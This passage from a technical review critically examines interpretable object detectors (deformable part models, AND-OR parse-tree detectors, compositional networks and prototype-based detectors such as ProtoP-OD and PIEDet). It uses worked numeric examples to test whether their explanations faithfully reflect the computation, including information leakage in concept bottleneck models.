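For every root position, the detector places each part where its response minus its cost is highest. It reports a detection if the total exceeds a threshold. These are invented numbers for the left person:

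| Term | Response | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.8 | none | 0.8 |
| Head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Torso | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Legs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 0.8 |

The decomposition is exact because the detector computes the score by adding these terms. This remains true when the detector searches for the best placement, since the score is still the sum at the chosen positions. Each response is also a weighted sum, so a reader could divide the head's 0.9 further among small patches of the image.

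The box can be explained in a similar way. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) uses linear regression to predict the box from the placement of the filters, so each edge is a weighted sum of the filters' positions and sizes plus a constant. If the bottom edge of the left person's box is too low, the sum shows which filter's position moved it down.

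Knowing a part's exact contribution is not enough to predict how the score would change without that part. If someone covered the head, the head filter would move to the next best place, perhaps with a response of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2. Its contribution would then fall from 0.8 to 0.3 rather than to zero. The root filter's response would probably fall too, because the root also covers the head. A deletion test could therefore give a different result from this explanation even though the explanation reports the computation correctly.

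The parts also have no guaranteed meaning. Training images had boxes around the objects but no labelled parts, and the training procedure initially placed eight parts wherever the root filter had its strongest weights. The names "head" and "right shoulder" come from people who looked at the finished filters. It can be unclear what the right parts for an object would be, and Felzenszwalb and colleagues give a sofa as an example.

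Knowing which of its models the detector used can still help to find faults. The system has several models for each class, such as one for cat faces and another for whole cats. The 20 highest-scoring false detections of cats were all cat faces, with boxes too small to count as correct. Felzenszwalb and colleagues found that the wrong model sometimes scored highest, and suggested calibrating the models' scores against each other.

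In their full system, the part contributions no longer add up to the final confidence, because a further classifier rescores each detection non-linearly. It uses the detection's original score and the highest score from each of the 20 object detectors in the image, so a high-scoring sofa detection can lower the confidence in a car. Rescoring raised average precision from 30.8% to 33.8%, averaged over the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2010.

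### Why convolutional detectors replaced them

Convolutional detectors were more accurate than earlier part-based detectors, and this seems to have been mainly because they used learned features, not because they lacked parts. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) rewrote the part model as a network, with one layer for each step of its search, and replaced HOG with learned features. On PASCAL VOC, the new detector clearly outperformed the HOG-based models and slightly outperformed a comparable version of R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN.

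Training was another obstacle. Felzenszwalb and colleagues had already noted that simple models often beat richer ones in practice because richer models are harder to train, especially without part labels.

Learned features make the explanation less complete. The part scores can still add up exactly, but each one is now computed from features produced by many layers of a network, so a person can no longer trace the head's score of 0.9 back to patterns of light and dark.

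### An AND-OR graph over the candidate box

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures*, put parts back into a convolutional detector. They started from R-FCN, a two-stage detector that divides each candidate box into a fixed grid and scores every cell. Their version chooses among many divisions of the box, again without labelled parts:

1. Divide the candidate box into a grid, such as 3 by 3 cells.
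2. Treat any rectangle of cells either as one part or as two smaller rectangles, separated by a straight vertical or horizontal cut.
3. Apply the same options to the smaller rectangles until they reach a minimum size.

An AND-OR graph stores the possible ways of cutting a box into rectangular parts. A terminal node is a rectangle kept whole as a part. An AND node cuts a rectangle in two and uses both pieces. An OR node is a choice between keeping a rectangle whole and each way of cutting it. Starting with the whole box and choosing one option at each OR node reached gives a parse tree. A 3 by 3 grid contains 36 rectangles but allows 1,241 parse trees. The graph stores each rectangle once, so the detector can find the best tree without listing every tree.

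Every terminal node has its own score map, which a small convolution computes from the backbone's features. The map holds a score for each class at each position, and the terminal's score for a class is the average of that class's scores inside the terminal's rectangle. The detector then combines these scores up the tree. An AND node adds the scores of its two pieces, and an OR node takes the highest score among its options. At the root, the detector divides the total by the number of parts in the winning tree, so that trees with different numbers of parts are comparable. It does this separately for each class, so the winning tree for "person" may divide a box differently from the winning tree for "dog".

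The score maps start with random weights, so taking the maximum early in training would pick arbitrary winning trees, and parts outside those trees would receive no updates. Wu and colleagues therefore begin with a "folding" stage, usually one or two passes through the training images, in which OR nodes average their options and every part learns. In the "unfolding" stage that follows, OR nodes take the maximum.

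### The winning tree need not have the best average

Suppose the left person's box has only two cells, a top half and a bottom half. For "person", the whole box scores 2.4, the top half 1.0 and the bottom half 1.6. The AND node adds the halves to get 2.6. The OR node takes the larger of 2.6 and 2.4, which selects the split. The winning tree has two parts, so the final class score is 2.6/2 = 1.3.

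The explanation shows two parts with scores of 1.0 and 1.6, but the whole box as a single part would have scored 2.4. The detector chooses the parse tree with the highest total, so it chooses the two parts, which total 2.6. The class score, however, is the average over the parts, which is 1.3 for the two parts and 2.4 for the whole box. The "best" parse tree is therefore not the one that gives the class the highest score.

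The rule also affects how many parts appear. The detector tends to favour fine divisions when the scores are positive, because adding more of them tends to raise the total, and coarse divisions when the scores are negative. If all three scores in the example changed sign, the halves would total −2.6, and the box would stay whole at −2.4. The detector may therefore divide a person into many parts only because the scores were positive.

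A higher score for a part can even lower the class score. If the bottom half scored 1.3 instead of 1.6, the halves would total 2.3, the detector would choose the whole box, and the class score would be 2.4. At 1.6, the detector chooses the split instead, and the class score falls to 1.3. A reader who saw 1.6 next to the bottom half would naturally take it as support for "person", when it actually lowered the class score. Training may make such cases rare, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

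The order of the cuts doesn't affect the score either, because the score depends only on the final layout of rectangles. A 2 by 2 grid cut into its four cells gets the same total whether the vertical or the horizontal cut comes first. When two orders give the same layout, the choice between them is arbitrary, even though the branches of the displayed tree look like a hierarchy of parts.

### Accuracy without a measure of interpretability

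Wu and colleagues compared their detector with R-FCN on PASCAL VOC 2007. AP@0.5 and AP@0.7 are average precision, in percent, when a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5 or 0.7. All versions in this table are "deformable", meaning their cells or parts can shift from their grid positions.

| Detector | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| R-FCN | 82.0 | 67.9 |
| AND-OR graph, 3 by 3 | 81.3 | 67.1 |
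| AND-OR graph, 5 by 5 | 82.1 | 67.9 |
| AND-OR graph, 7 by 7 | 82.0 | 68.6 |
| AND-OR graph, 7 by 7, folding stage only | 81.7 | 67.8 |

On PASCAL VOC 2012, the 7 by 7 graph had an AP@0.5 of 78.4%, against 78.3% for R-FCN. The parse trees therefore caused essentially no loss of accuracy on these datasets. The larger graphs were slower than R-FCN, taking about 0.78 seconds per image with the 7 by 7 graph and 1.3 with the 5 by 5 graph, compared with 0.36 for R-FCN. The 3 by 3 graph was faster, at 0.25 seconds. Some of the code was unoptimised, and the 7 by 7 graph allowed no part narrower than two cells because the full version was too slow to train.

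The last row of the table is the most informative about the explanations. After folding alone, the detector averages over the options instead of selecting a tree, yet it is almost as accurate as the version that selects one. Accuracy is therefore no evidence that the selected trees capture the structure of objects, since the detector would do about as well even if they were fairly arbitrary.

The evidence for the trees is a set of pictures, one random example per class. The pictures come from a 7 by 7 version without deformable parts, which had an AP@0.5 of 81.1%, not from the version with the best reported results. In a deformable version, parts can shift, so the drawn rectangle would not show exactly where the detector had read the features.

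Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not readily measure interpretability quantitatively. They call the parse tree a "qualitatively extractive rationale", and the survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) describes it in the same terms. The description is fair as long as "qualitatively" is read strictly. The pictures show that the detector can display a division of the box, but not whether the division is stable or helps anyone predict what the detector will do.

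### What the parse tree leaves out

Assessing a built-in explanation means asking whether the displayed quantity is used to compute the output, what else the output depends on, and whether the picture is correct. A part-based detector meets the first condition because it computes its class score from the part scores shown in the parse tree. In a tree with two parts, raising one part's score by 0.1 raises the class score by 0.05, as long as the detector still selects the same tree. This links the explanation to the output more firmly than a post-hoc heat map can.

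The tree does not explain the box. Wu and colleagues changed only the grid size in the branch that adjusts the box, so that branch never uses the tree. For example, if the left person's box stops short of the shoes, the tree can't explain why.

The class score also depends on the parts that were not selected. In the example, the whole box's score of 2.4 does not enter the final average, but raising it above 2.6 would replace the tree. The label also depends on the scores of the other classes. For PASCAL VOC, the detector scores 20 classes and the background, each with its own tree, so explaining why it labeled a box "person" rather than "dog" requires both trees. The detector can only score a box that the proposal stage has supplied.

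The picture of the parts is the least reliable piece of the explanation. A rectangle over the head does not show that the score came only from the head, because the features inside it have receptive fields larger than a grid cell. The rectangles also follow the grid rather than the body, so an edge may cut through the middle of a face. Training does not reward a part for covering the same piece of anatomy in two photographs.

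### The 2019 version

Wu and Song substantially changed the design in their 2019 conference paper, *Towards Interpretable Object Detection by Unfolding Latent Structures*, and now built it on Faster R-CNN. Each terminal node holds a short feature vector instead of class scores, and a small value network assigns each terminal a value, which guides the choice of tree. AND nodes average their pieces instead of adding them. The features of the selected parts then go through a fully connected layer used to predict both the class and the box.

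Two of the earlier problems are now smaller. With averaging, adding parts no longer automatically raises a tree's value, and in the two-cell example the whole box would have the higher value, 2.4 to 1.3. The tree also now influences the box as well as the class.

The averaging gives equal weight to the two sides of each cut. Consider a box divided into three strips with the values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Separating the first strip before the others gives (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If the 0.9 is in the middle, the three strips can score at most 0.45. A division can therefore score higher when its best part lies at an edge, regardless of what the object looks like.

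The new design also lacks the 2017 version's simple link between part scores and class score, so it reveals less about how each part affected the decision. The fully connected layer weighs and combines the part features, so the tree shows which parts entered the calculation but not how much each supported "person". The value network takes the features of all the terminals as input and rescales the selected ones, so a rejected part can still change the result by changing how the selected parts are rescaled.

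Wu and Song tested three ways of using the values. The basic version rescales all the parts, the sparse version keeps only those with the highest values, and the adversarial version removes exactly those parts, to push the network to explore other divisions. These are the results for the 5 by 5 graph:

| Detector | VOC 2007, AP@0.5 | COCO, box AP |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 82.1 | 38.5 |
| Basic version | 82.1 | 38.2 |
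| Sparse version | 80.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial version | 81.4 | 38.0 |

The sparse version would give the shortest explanations, but it was the least accurate. The trees in the paper's opening examples come from the adversarial version. Wu and Song concede that the learned graph is not easy to interpret, and they again list the lack of a quantitative measure as a limitation. They propose training the detector to concentrate on a few divisions per class and to keep the same division when an image changes slightly. Both properties could be measured, but they leave them for later work. Wu called the system "a significant step toward achieving fully transparent AI" in a news release from his university, NC State, and said that the team was still working on a quantitative version.

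### Compositional networks and hidden objects

The case for part-based detectors is stronger when something hides most of the object. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that identifies which positions look like the object and which look like something in front of it.

A compositional network keeps the convolutional backbone but replaces the final layers with a probability model. The model has a dictionary of typical local features and stores how likely each one is at each position for each class and viewpoint, for example how likely a wheel-like feature is at the lower left of a car seen from the side. The probability of the whole feature map is the product of the probabilities at each position, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per position, much like the sum in a deformable part model.

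At each position, the network also considers an occluder model, learned from images without the object, and uses whichever explanation fits better. Take a bicycle behind a fence, with two positions and invented log-probabilities. At the visible wheel, the bicycle model gives −1 and the occluder model −4. At the hidden wheel, they give −9 and −3. The bicycle model alone would total −10, but choosing the better explanation at each position gives −1 − 3 = −4. The hidden wheel can no longer ruin the score, and the network's choices form a map of what it treated as hidden. (The real model also includes the prior probability of occlusion.)

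To find the box, the network slides three such models across the feature map, one for the object's centre and two for opposite corners. Each position adds its vote, and the two most likely corners define the box. A user can therefore explain the box itself by inspecting the votes for each corner, which the 2017 parse tree does not allow.

The detector also separates the object from its surroundings. The user sets a weight ω in advance to control how much the context model counts. At ω = 0.5 the detector behaves like the original compositional network, and at ω = 0 it ignores the context model. In one example with ω = 0.5, blue sky led the detector to place an aeroplane wrongly, and a lower ω improved the location. A developer can therefore adjust how much the detector relies on context as well as view a map of it.

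Wang and colleagues tested vehicles with objects pasted over them, and vehicles in COCO photographs that were really hidden to different degrees. These are average precisions in percent at an IoU of 0.5:

| Detector | Pasted, none | Pasted, heaviest | COCO, lightest | COCO, heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.0 | 27.0 | 81.7 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained with patches cut out | 97.4 | 37.5 | 84.3 | 33.3 |
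| Faster R-CNN, trained with pasted objects | not reported | not reported | 85.1 | 45.6 |
| Compositional, ω = 0.2 | 92.6 | 68.2 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| Compositional, ω = 0 | 94.0 | 66.8 | 91.8 | 54.4 |

The network detects heavily occluded objects much better than Faster R-CNN does. The abstract's 35-point gain on COCO is over a Faster R-CNN that had never trained on hidden objects, and the gain over the version trained with pasted objects is 14 points. Faster R-CNN was better on fully visible vehicles. The tests covered six vehicle classes at a fixed scale and counted only the most confident box in each image, so they provide little evidence about crowds or two people side by side.

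Much of the gain came from the votes for the corners. When the compositional network used Faster R-CNN's region proposals with ω = 0, its mean score over all levels of pasted occlusion was 59.6%, compared with 81.4% when it voted for the box. The explicit parts therefore improve accuracy in this detector, whereas in the parse-tree detectors they left it roughly unchanged.

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the robustness to the networks' ability to roughly locate the occluders and then concentrate on the visible parts. This conclusion comes from classification experiments. It fits the detection results, but it doesn't establish that the occlusion map faithfully shows what the detector used. The features at a visible wheel may include some of the fence beside it, because the convolutional backbone computes each feature from a surrounding area of the image. One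 could test the map by replacing the regions marked as hidden with other clutter and checking whether the score and the box stay nearly the same.

### Encoding each part alone

More recent work tries to stop information from leaking between parts. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) present IsoPartFormer, an image classifier built on a vision transformer, a network whose layers exchange information between all patches of an image. They first measured this leakage in earlier part-based classifiers. After they replaced a part's pixels with the mean colour, these classifiers still assigned the part 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image.

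IsoPartFormer divides the object into six parts and passes each through the network separately. It then processes the parts in pairs, starting from the features computed for each part alone. The class score is the sum of six part terms and fifteen pair terms, each of which measures similarity to a learned example for the class. If the head and the legs are weak evidence separately but strong evidence together, the combined evidence can appear in their pair term.

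Tomczyk and colleagues compared each part's reported importance with the effect of removing it. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the competing methods. The design almost guarantees a high correlation because removing one part cannot change the isolated terms of the others, but readers also want this property. The classifier had a higher mean accuracy over 11 datasets than the earlier interpretable models.

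The parts are not completely isolated. Before separating them, the network finds them using features computed from the whole object. Each part's term is also weighted by the part's share of the object's area, so enlarging the torso reduces the head's weight. Within a part, the only explanation is one similarity score from a large transformer.

*DisParQ* (2026), which is also not a detector, measures the importance of each part without requiring the terms to add up. It describes an image by a set of discovered parts, removes one from the description and recalculates the prediction. The four most important parts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total drop in the class score from removing parts that supported the prediction. Because this deletion test changes the model's own description of the image, it doesn't need to cover pixels with black squares, but it can still underestimate a part's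 importance when another part provides interchangeable evidence.

IsoPartFormer crops each image to a single foreground object before dividing it into parts, so turning it into a detector would take more than predicting a box. With two people side by side, the detector would first have to decide which head belongs to which legs, and that decision would itself need an explanation. The detector would also need separate terms for the edges of the box.

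## What does a prototype-based detector reveal about its decision?

A parse tree shows where the parts of a box lie, but not what pattern each part matched. Prototypes, which are learned vectors stored in the network, are meant to show that pattern.

The idea comes from ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that Rudin offers as her alternative to black boxes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes. The backbone turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of features, and the network measures the squared distance *d*² between each prototype and the features at each grid position. It then computes

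similarity = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)],

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a position at *d*² = 1 scores 0.7. ProtoPNet keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the photograph, and the score of a species is a weighted sum of these values. For one clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.45 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Training also replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch in a training photograph of the same species, so a user can look at that patch, although Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, argue that such pictures mislead about location.

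A detector can't copy this design directly, because keeping only the highest similarity discards its position. In the photograph of two people, the result would be the same whichever person's head had matched. The detectors ProtoP-OD and PIEDet therefore keep a value for every position. ProtoP-OD places its prototypes in the middle of the network, before the transformer, while PIEDet places them at the end, where the network outputs the class score.

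### ProtoP-OD: prototypes before the transformer

Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoP-OD*, started from Deformable DETR, a version of DETR in which each query draws on a few sampled positions instead of the whole feature map. They inserted a "prototype neck" between the backbone and the transformer. At each grid position, the neck works as follows:

1. Two small layers adapt the backbone's features.
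2. A linear layer computes a similarity score for each of 300 prototypes. The prototypes are the layer's weight vectors, and the score is the inner product of the prototype and the features, plus a constant.
3. The neck converts the 300 scores into activations that add up to 1.
4. Another layer turns the activations into a compact feature vector. The transformer receives only these vectors, and computes both the classes and the boxes from them.

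The third step has three variants. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so every prototype keeps some activation. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the rest add up to 1. Argmax gives 1 to the highest score and 0 to all the others. These are invented scores for three prototypes at the left person's head:

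| Prototype | Similarity score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Torso | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Users of ProtoP-OD have to work out what each prototype means by looking at where it is active, because prototypes have no labels such as "head" and, unlike ProtoPNet's, aren't tied to training patches. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues fixed only the class of each prototype before training. Most classes have three or four prototypes, and "person" has seven.

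An extra training term, the alignment loss, makes the assignment mean something. It places a bell-shaped set of weights over each object's box, centred on the middle, with standard deviations of a sixth of the box's width and height. It then computes

share = sum over positions of (weight × total activation of the prototypes assigned to the object's class)

and adds the average of −log(0.001 + share) to the training loss. If "person" prototypes hold 80% of the weighted activation on the left person, the penalty is 0.22. If they hold 20%, it is 1.60.

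The weights extend beyond the object's outline, so the loss also rewards "person" prototypes for being active on the background near people. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues report that, as a result, prototypes of common classes take over background areas. In a version with half as many prototypes, one "person" prototype marked both torsos and background. An active "person" prototype therefore doesn't prove that a person is at that spot.

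### What a product map shows

To explain a detection, ProtoP-OD multiplies two maps. The first shows the decoder's attention to each position for that detection, averaged over all its layers and attention heads. The second shows how active each prototype was at each position. If the attention on the left person's head is 0.5 and the "head" prototype has an activation of 0.75 there, the product map shows that prototype's colour with a strength of 0.375.

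Example maps show different prototypes on heads, bodies, ties and the gaps between people. On a photograph of overlapping teddy bears, two prototypes concentrated on the edges that separate the bears. When two people stand side by side, these maps have an advantage over a plain heat map, which has only one colour and so could not distinguish evidence for "person" from evidence about where one person ends and the next begins.

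The activations lie on the path to the output, because the transformer receives nothing else from the image. The product map is a less direct record of the computation. As in DETR, the encoder mixes information between positions before the decoder reads it, but the product map combines the decoder's attention with activations from before that mixing. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues used only two encoder layers, fewer than in Deformable DETR, to keep the encoder's output similar to the prototype features, but they didn't measure how similar it was. The network also never uses the averaged attention that goes into the map. One product map covers both the class and the box, so if the left person's box stops at the elbow, the map cannot show which prototype put the edge there.

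### Accuracy and four clarity scores

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues describe their maps with four scores, all of which are better when lower:

- Exclusion error is the share of activation that does not belong to the most active prototype at a position, averaged over the image. In the softmax example above it is 43%.
- Alignment error is the share of activation, weighted by attention, that belongs to prototypes of the wrong class.
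- Perplexity measures how many prototypes the whole image uses. An image that used 20 prototypes equally would score 20.
- The last score is the average number of prototypes with any activation at a position.

These are their results on COCO, averaged over three training runs. All versions have the same backbone, ResNet50.

| Version | mAP | Perplexity | Alignment error | Exclusion error | Active prototypes |
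|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prototype neck | 40.0 | | | | |
| Softmax, 300 prototypes | 38.0 | 71.5 | 20.9% | 65.6% | 300 |
| Softmax, 150 prototypes | 37.8 | 51.0 | 20.7% | 63.7% | 150 |
| Softmax, strong alignment loss | 35.8 | 51.0 | 14.4% | 51.7% | 300 |
| Sparsemax | 36.7 | 33.4 | 22.6% | 62.7% | 8.5 |
| Argmax | 33.3 | 22.6 | 27.9% | 0% | 1 |

Adding the neck lowers mAP by 2 points with softmax and nearly 7 with argmax. Most of the example maps come from another model, called "large", which uses softmax and reaches 40.69. Comparing this with the 40.0 baseline doesn't isolate the neck's effect, because the large model has a bigger backbone, ResNet101, and there is no figure for that backbone without the neck. The other example model uses sparsemax, has an mAP of 36.73 and keeps about 8 prototypes active per position, compared with all 300 in the large model. The 4-point gap between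 the two models reflects their different backbones as well as the difference between softmax and sparsemax.

In the large model, the exclusion error is 59%, so the most active prototype at a typical position accounts for only 41% of the activation there. The maps give separate colours to a few prototypes and a single shared colour to all the rest, so they omit much of what the transformer receives. Sparsemax cuts the number of active prototypes from 300 to about 8, but the sparsemax example model still has an exclusion error of 62%.

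The two example models also have alignment errors of 41% and 47%, about twice those of the versions in the table. The difference is odd for the sparsemax model, since its other scores nearly match those of the sparsemax version above. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues don't explain it.

The four scores measure how tidy the maps are. They don't test faithfulness, because none involves changing a prototype to see whether the detection changes. If the transformer made no use of the "head" prototype, all four scores could stay the same. Argmax guarantees a perfect exclusion error and a single active prototype, whatever the network has learned.

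Rath-Manakidis and colleagues nevertheless call the explanations faithful and causally relevant, arguing that all image information must pass through the neck. They leave the direct test, removing prototype activations and observing the response, to future work. For example, one could set the "head" prototype's activation to zero inside the left person's box, rescale the other activations and run the transformer again.

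### How soft activations carry unnamed information

Although everything passes through the neck, the maps are a complete explanation only if they show all of it, and with softmax they don't. Taking the logarithm of the activations recovers all 300 similarity scores, except for a single constant added to all of them. The neck computes those scores from 256 features, so the activations can in principle preserve almost all the information in those features.

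Suppose the "head" prototype has an activation of 0.57 when a person faces left and 0.61 when the person faces right. The two values look the same on the map, and a user would read both as "head". But the transformer could use the difference to determine which side of the head the body is on and place the box accordingly, an effect researchers call leakage.

A model's score for a named concept can carry information about more than that concept. Most of what researchers know about this comes from classifiers called concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predict the label from the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built one to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from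 the data, so the true answer to both concepts was always "no". A classifier given those true answers could only guess whether a digit was odd or even, but one given the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time. A predicted probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between, for example, "four" and "not four", so it also carries information about other aspects of the digit's appearance.

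*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(label | hard concepts) − H(label | hard concepts and soft scores),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With as many odd digits as even ones, the hard concepts in Mahinpei and colleagues' example leave 1 bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 69% means that at most 0.89 bits remain once the soft scores are known, so the scores leak at least 0.11 bits.

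In that experiment, the concept predictor never saw the odd-or-even labels. Training both stages together can make leakage much worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data in which the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, and trained a model with only two of them. A network given the true values of those two had an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its soft scores for the two concepts had learned to encode the third as well. ProtoP-OD also trains its prototypes jointly with the rest of the detector, so leakage can reduce its training loss in the same way.

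### What argmax stops, and what it doesn't

Argmax removes the channel described in the example of the head. The transformer receives only which prototype won at each position, not by how much, so values of 0.57 and 0.61 become the same input. With 300 prototypes, each position can carry at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues say only that this version *can* give a sufficient description of what the detector keeps from the backbone. This is fair, provided that the map shows every winning prototype in its own colour.

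*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) goes further for classifiers, stating that models with hard concepts have no leakage by definition. That definition requires the model to convert the concepts to binary values and to learn them independently of the final task. ProtoP-OD with argmax meets only the first condition. On a grid of 60 by 40 positions, the transformer still receives 2,400 winning prototypes, and joint training could give their arrangement a meaning that no single colour reveals.

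Hard values can also carry information that their names don't suggest. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the CUB dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. They first trained classifiers on the human annotations alone, which identified species with at most 37.5% accuracy. They then fitted a simple classifier to just the concept scores from trained models to test how well those scores identified the species. "CBM" is a standard concept bottleneck model, and "CEM" also passes a hidden vector for each concept to the label predictor.

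| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From soft scores | From hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, labels for each image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, labels for each image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM, same labels for a whole species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, same labels for a whole species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

When all photographs of a species share the same concept labels, converting the concept scores to binary values changes almost nothing. With such labels, a model can recognise the species first, from any part of the picture, and then fill in the matching concepts. It may therefore report a curved beak even if the beak is hidden.

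The annotations are noisy, so Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as a rough reference rather than a ceiling. They traced most of the extra information to how much of the image each concept score could use. When every score was restricted to a 33-by-33-pixel patch, the accuracy recoverable from soft scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for wings and tails were often based on the head.

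ProtoP-OD's alignment loss resembles these species-wide labels, because it rewards any "person" prototype for being active on a person, whatever part of the body is there. The backbone's features also draw on a wide area of the image. A "person" prototype may therefore win at the left person's elbow because the backbone has already recognised a person from the face. The map then correctly shows which prototype won, but the explanation amounts to "person, because the backbone found a person". Strengthening the alignment loss lowers the alignment error but may worsen this problem.

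Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) objects to treating leakage as a defect. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only its named concepts will be inaccurate. He adds that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This is a convincing defence of accuracy and of the user's ability to correct a model, but it doesn't make a map complete. A user who wants to know why the detector found the person on the left still needs to know that the map leaves something out. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is harmless, but want its source identified before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts.

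ProtoP-OD loses 4.7 points of mAP when argmax replaces softmax. This loss may reflect both the detector's reliance on leaked information and the difficulty of training with argmax. Small changes in the scores usually don't change which score is highest, so they give training no signal. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues worked around this by passing the training signal back as though argmax were not there, at a hundredth of its strength. When they used argmax on 75% of the training images and softmax in the test, mAP was only 34.3. Restoring the soft values at test time thus recovered little, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because the detector had not learned to use them or because the training had gone less well.

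Few object detectors have concept bottlenecks. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses a pretrained detector to crop objects, finds concepts in each crop, and labels the whole image. The concepts help explain the image's label, but not why the detector returned those boxes.

### PIEDet: one prototype per class and scale

*PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes to a one-stage detector of the YOLOv8 type. Such a detector works on feature maps at three scales, with grid positions 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. At every position, one branch computes the class scores and another computes the box. PIEDet changes only the class branch. Each scale has one prototype for every class and one for the background, so a detector with 12 classes has 39 prototypes.

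If *z* is the feature vector at a position, *p̂* the prototype of class *k* rescaled to length 1, and *b* a constant learned for that class, the response is

*S* = σ(⟨*z*, *p̂*⟩ + *b*),

where ⟨*z*, *p̂*⟩ is the inner product and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is equation 4 of the paper. Equation 5 turns the responses into an explanation. It enlarges the response maps of the three scales to the size of the image, averages them, and stretches the result so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1:

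map for class *k* = stretch[(*S* at scale 1 + *S* at scale 2 + *S* at scale 3) / 3].

Two extra losses shape the prototypes. The first pushes all the singular values of the matrix of prototypes towards 1, which makes the prototypes perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Two prototypes of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 give singular values of 1.34 and 0.45 and a penalty of 0.89, and the penalty is zero when they are perpendicular. The second, a matching loss, pushes the response for "person" towards 1 inside annotated boxes of people and towards 0 everywhere else, and it assigns objects to scales by size.

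PIEDet is more accurate than the YOLOv8 detector it builds on. These are mAP values at an IoU of 0.5, an easier standard than the one behind ProtoP-OD's figures:

| Dataset | YOLOv8 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|
| ExDark (low light) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| RTTS (real haze) | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012-FOG (artificial haze) | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| VOC2012 (normal photographs) | 62.3 | 66.3 |

It also has 3% fewer weights and runs slightly faster. The gains seem to depend on the particular combination of losses. On ExDark, the matching loss alone, without the assignment to scales, lowered mAP from 64.4 to 58.6, while the first loss alone raised it to 66.5. Replacing the first loss with a simpler penalty on the cosine similarity between prototypes gave 62.9, worse than plain YOLOv8. Xiang and colleagues don't test the prototype layer without any extra loss, so the results don't show that the gains come from comparing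 features with prototypes. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs, and the RTTS baseline is 74.4 in one table and 74.6 in another.

### The prototype response is an ordinary class score

The class branch of an ordinary one-stage detector typically ends with a linear classifier, which computes

*S* = σ(⟨*z*, *w*⟩ + *b*),

where *w* is a learned weight vector for the class. Equation 4 is the same formula with *w* fixed to length 1. This takes away little freedom, because the layers before it can make up for shorter weights by producing longer features. The "prototype" is a weight vector, and the response map is the map of class scores that such a detector computes anyway. The extra losses change the values in the map, but not what kind of quantity it is.

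PIEDet doesn't lose accuracy to its prototypes as ProtoP-OD does, because they come after all the other layers of the class branch and don't restrict those layers. ProtoP-OD changes the information that reaches the transformer, and with argmax it discards most of it.

A high response also doesn't mean that the features resemble the prototype. With a prototype of (0.8, 0.6) and a constant of −2, features identical to the prototype have an inner product of 1 and a response of σ(−1) = 0.27. Features of (3, 1) point in a slightly different direction but are longer, so their inner product is 3 and their response is σ(1) = 0.73. In ProtoPNet, an exact match always gets the highest possible similarity, whereas here a poorer match can score higher because its feature vector is longer. This can also happen with the inner products in ProtoP-OD.

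Saralajew and colleagues measured this effect in a bird classifier. When they fixed only the length of the weight vectors, as PIEDet does, the length of the feature vectors accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the concept scores, and their direction for 0.5%. The proportions may differ in PIEDet, but its formula also doesn't fix the length of the feature vectors.

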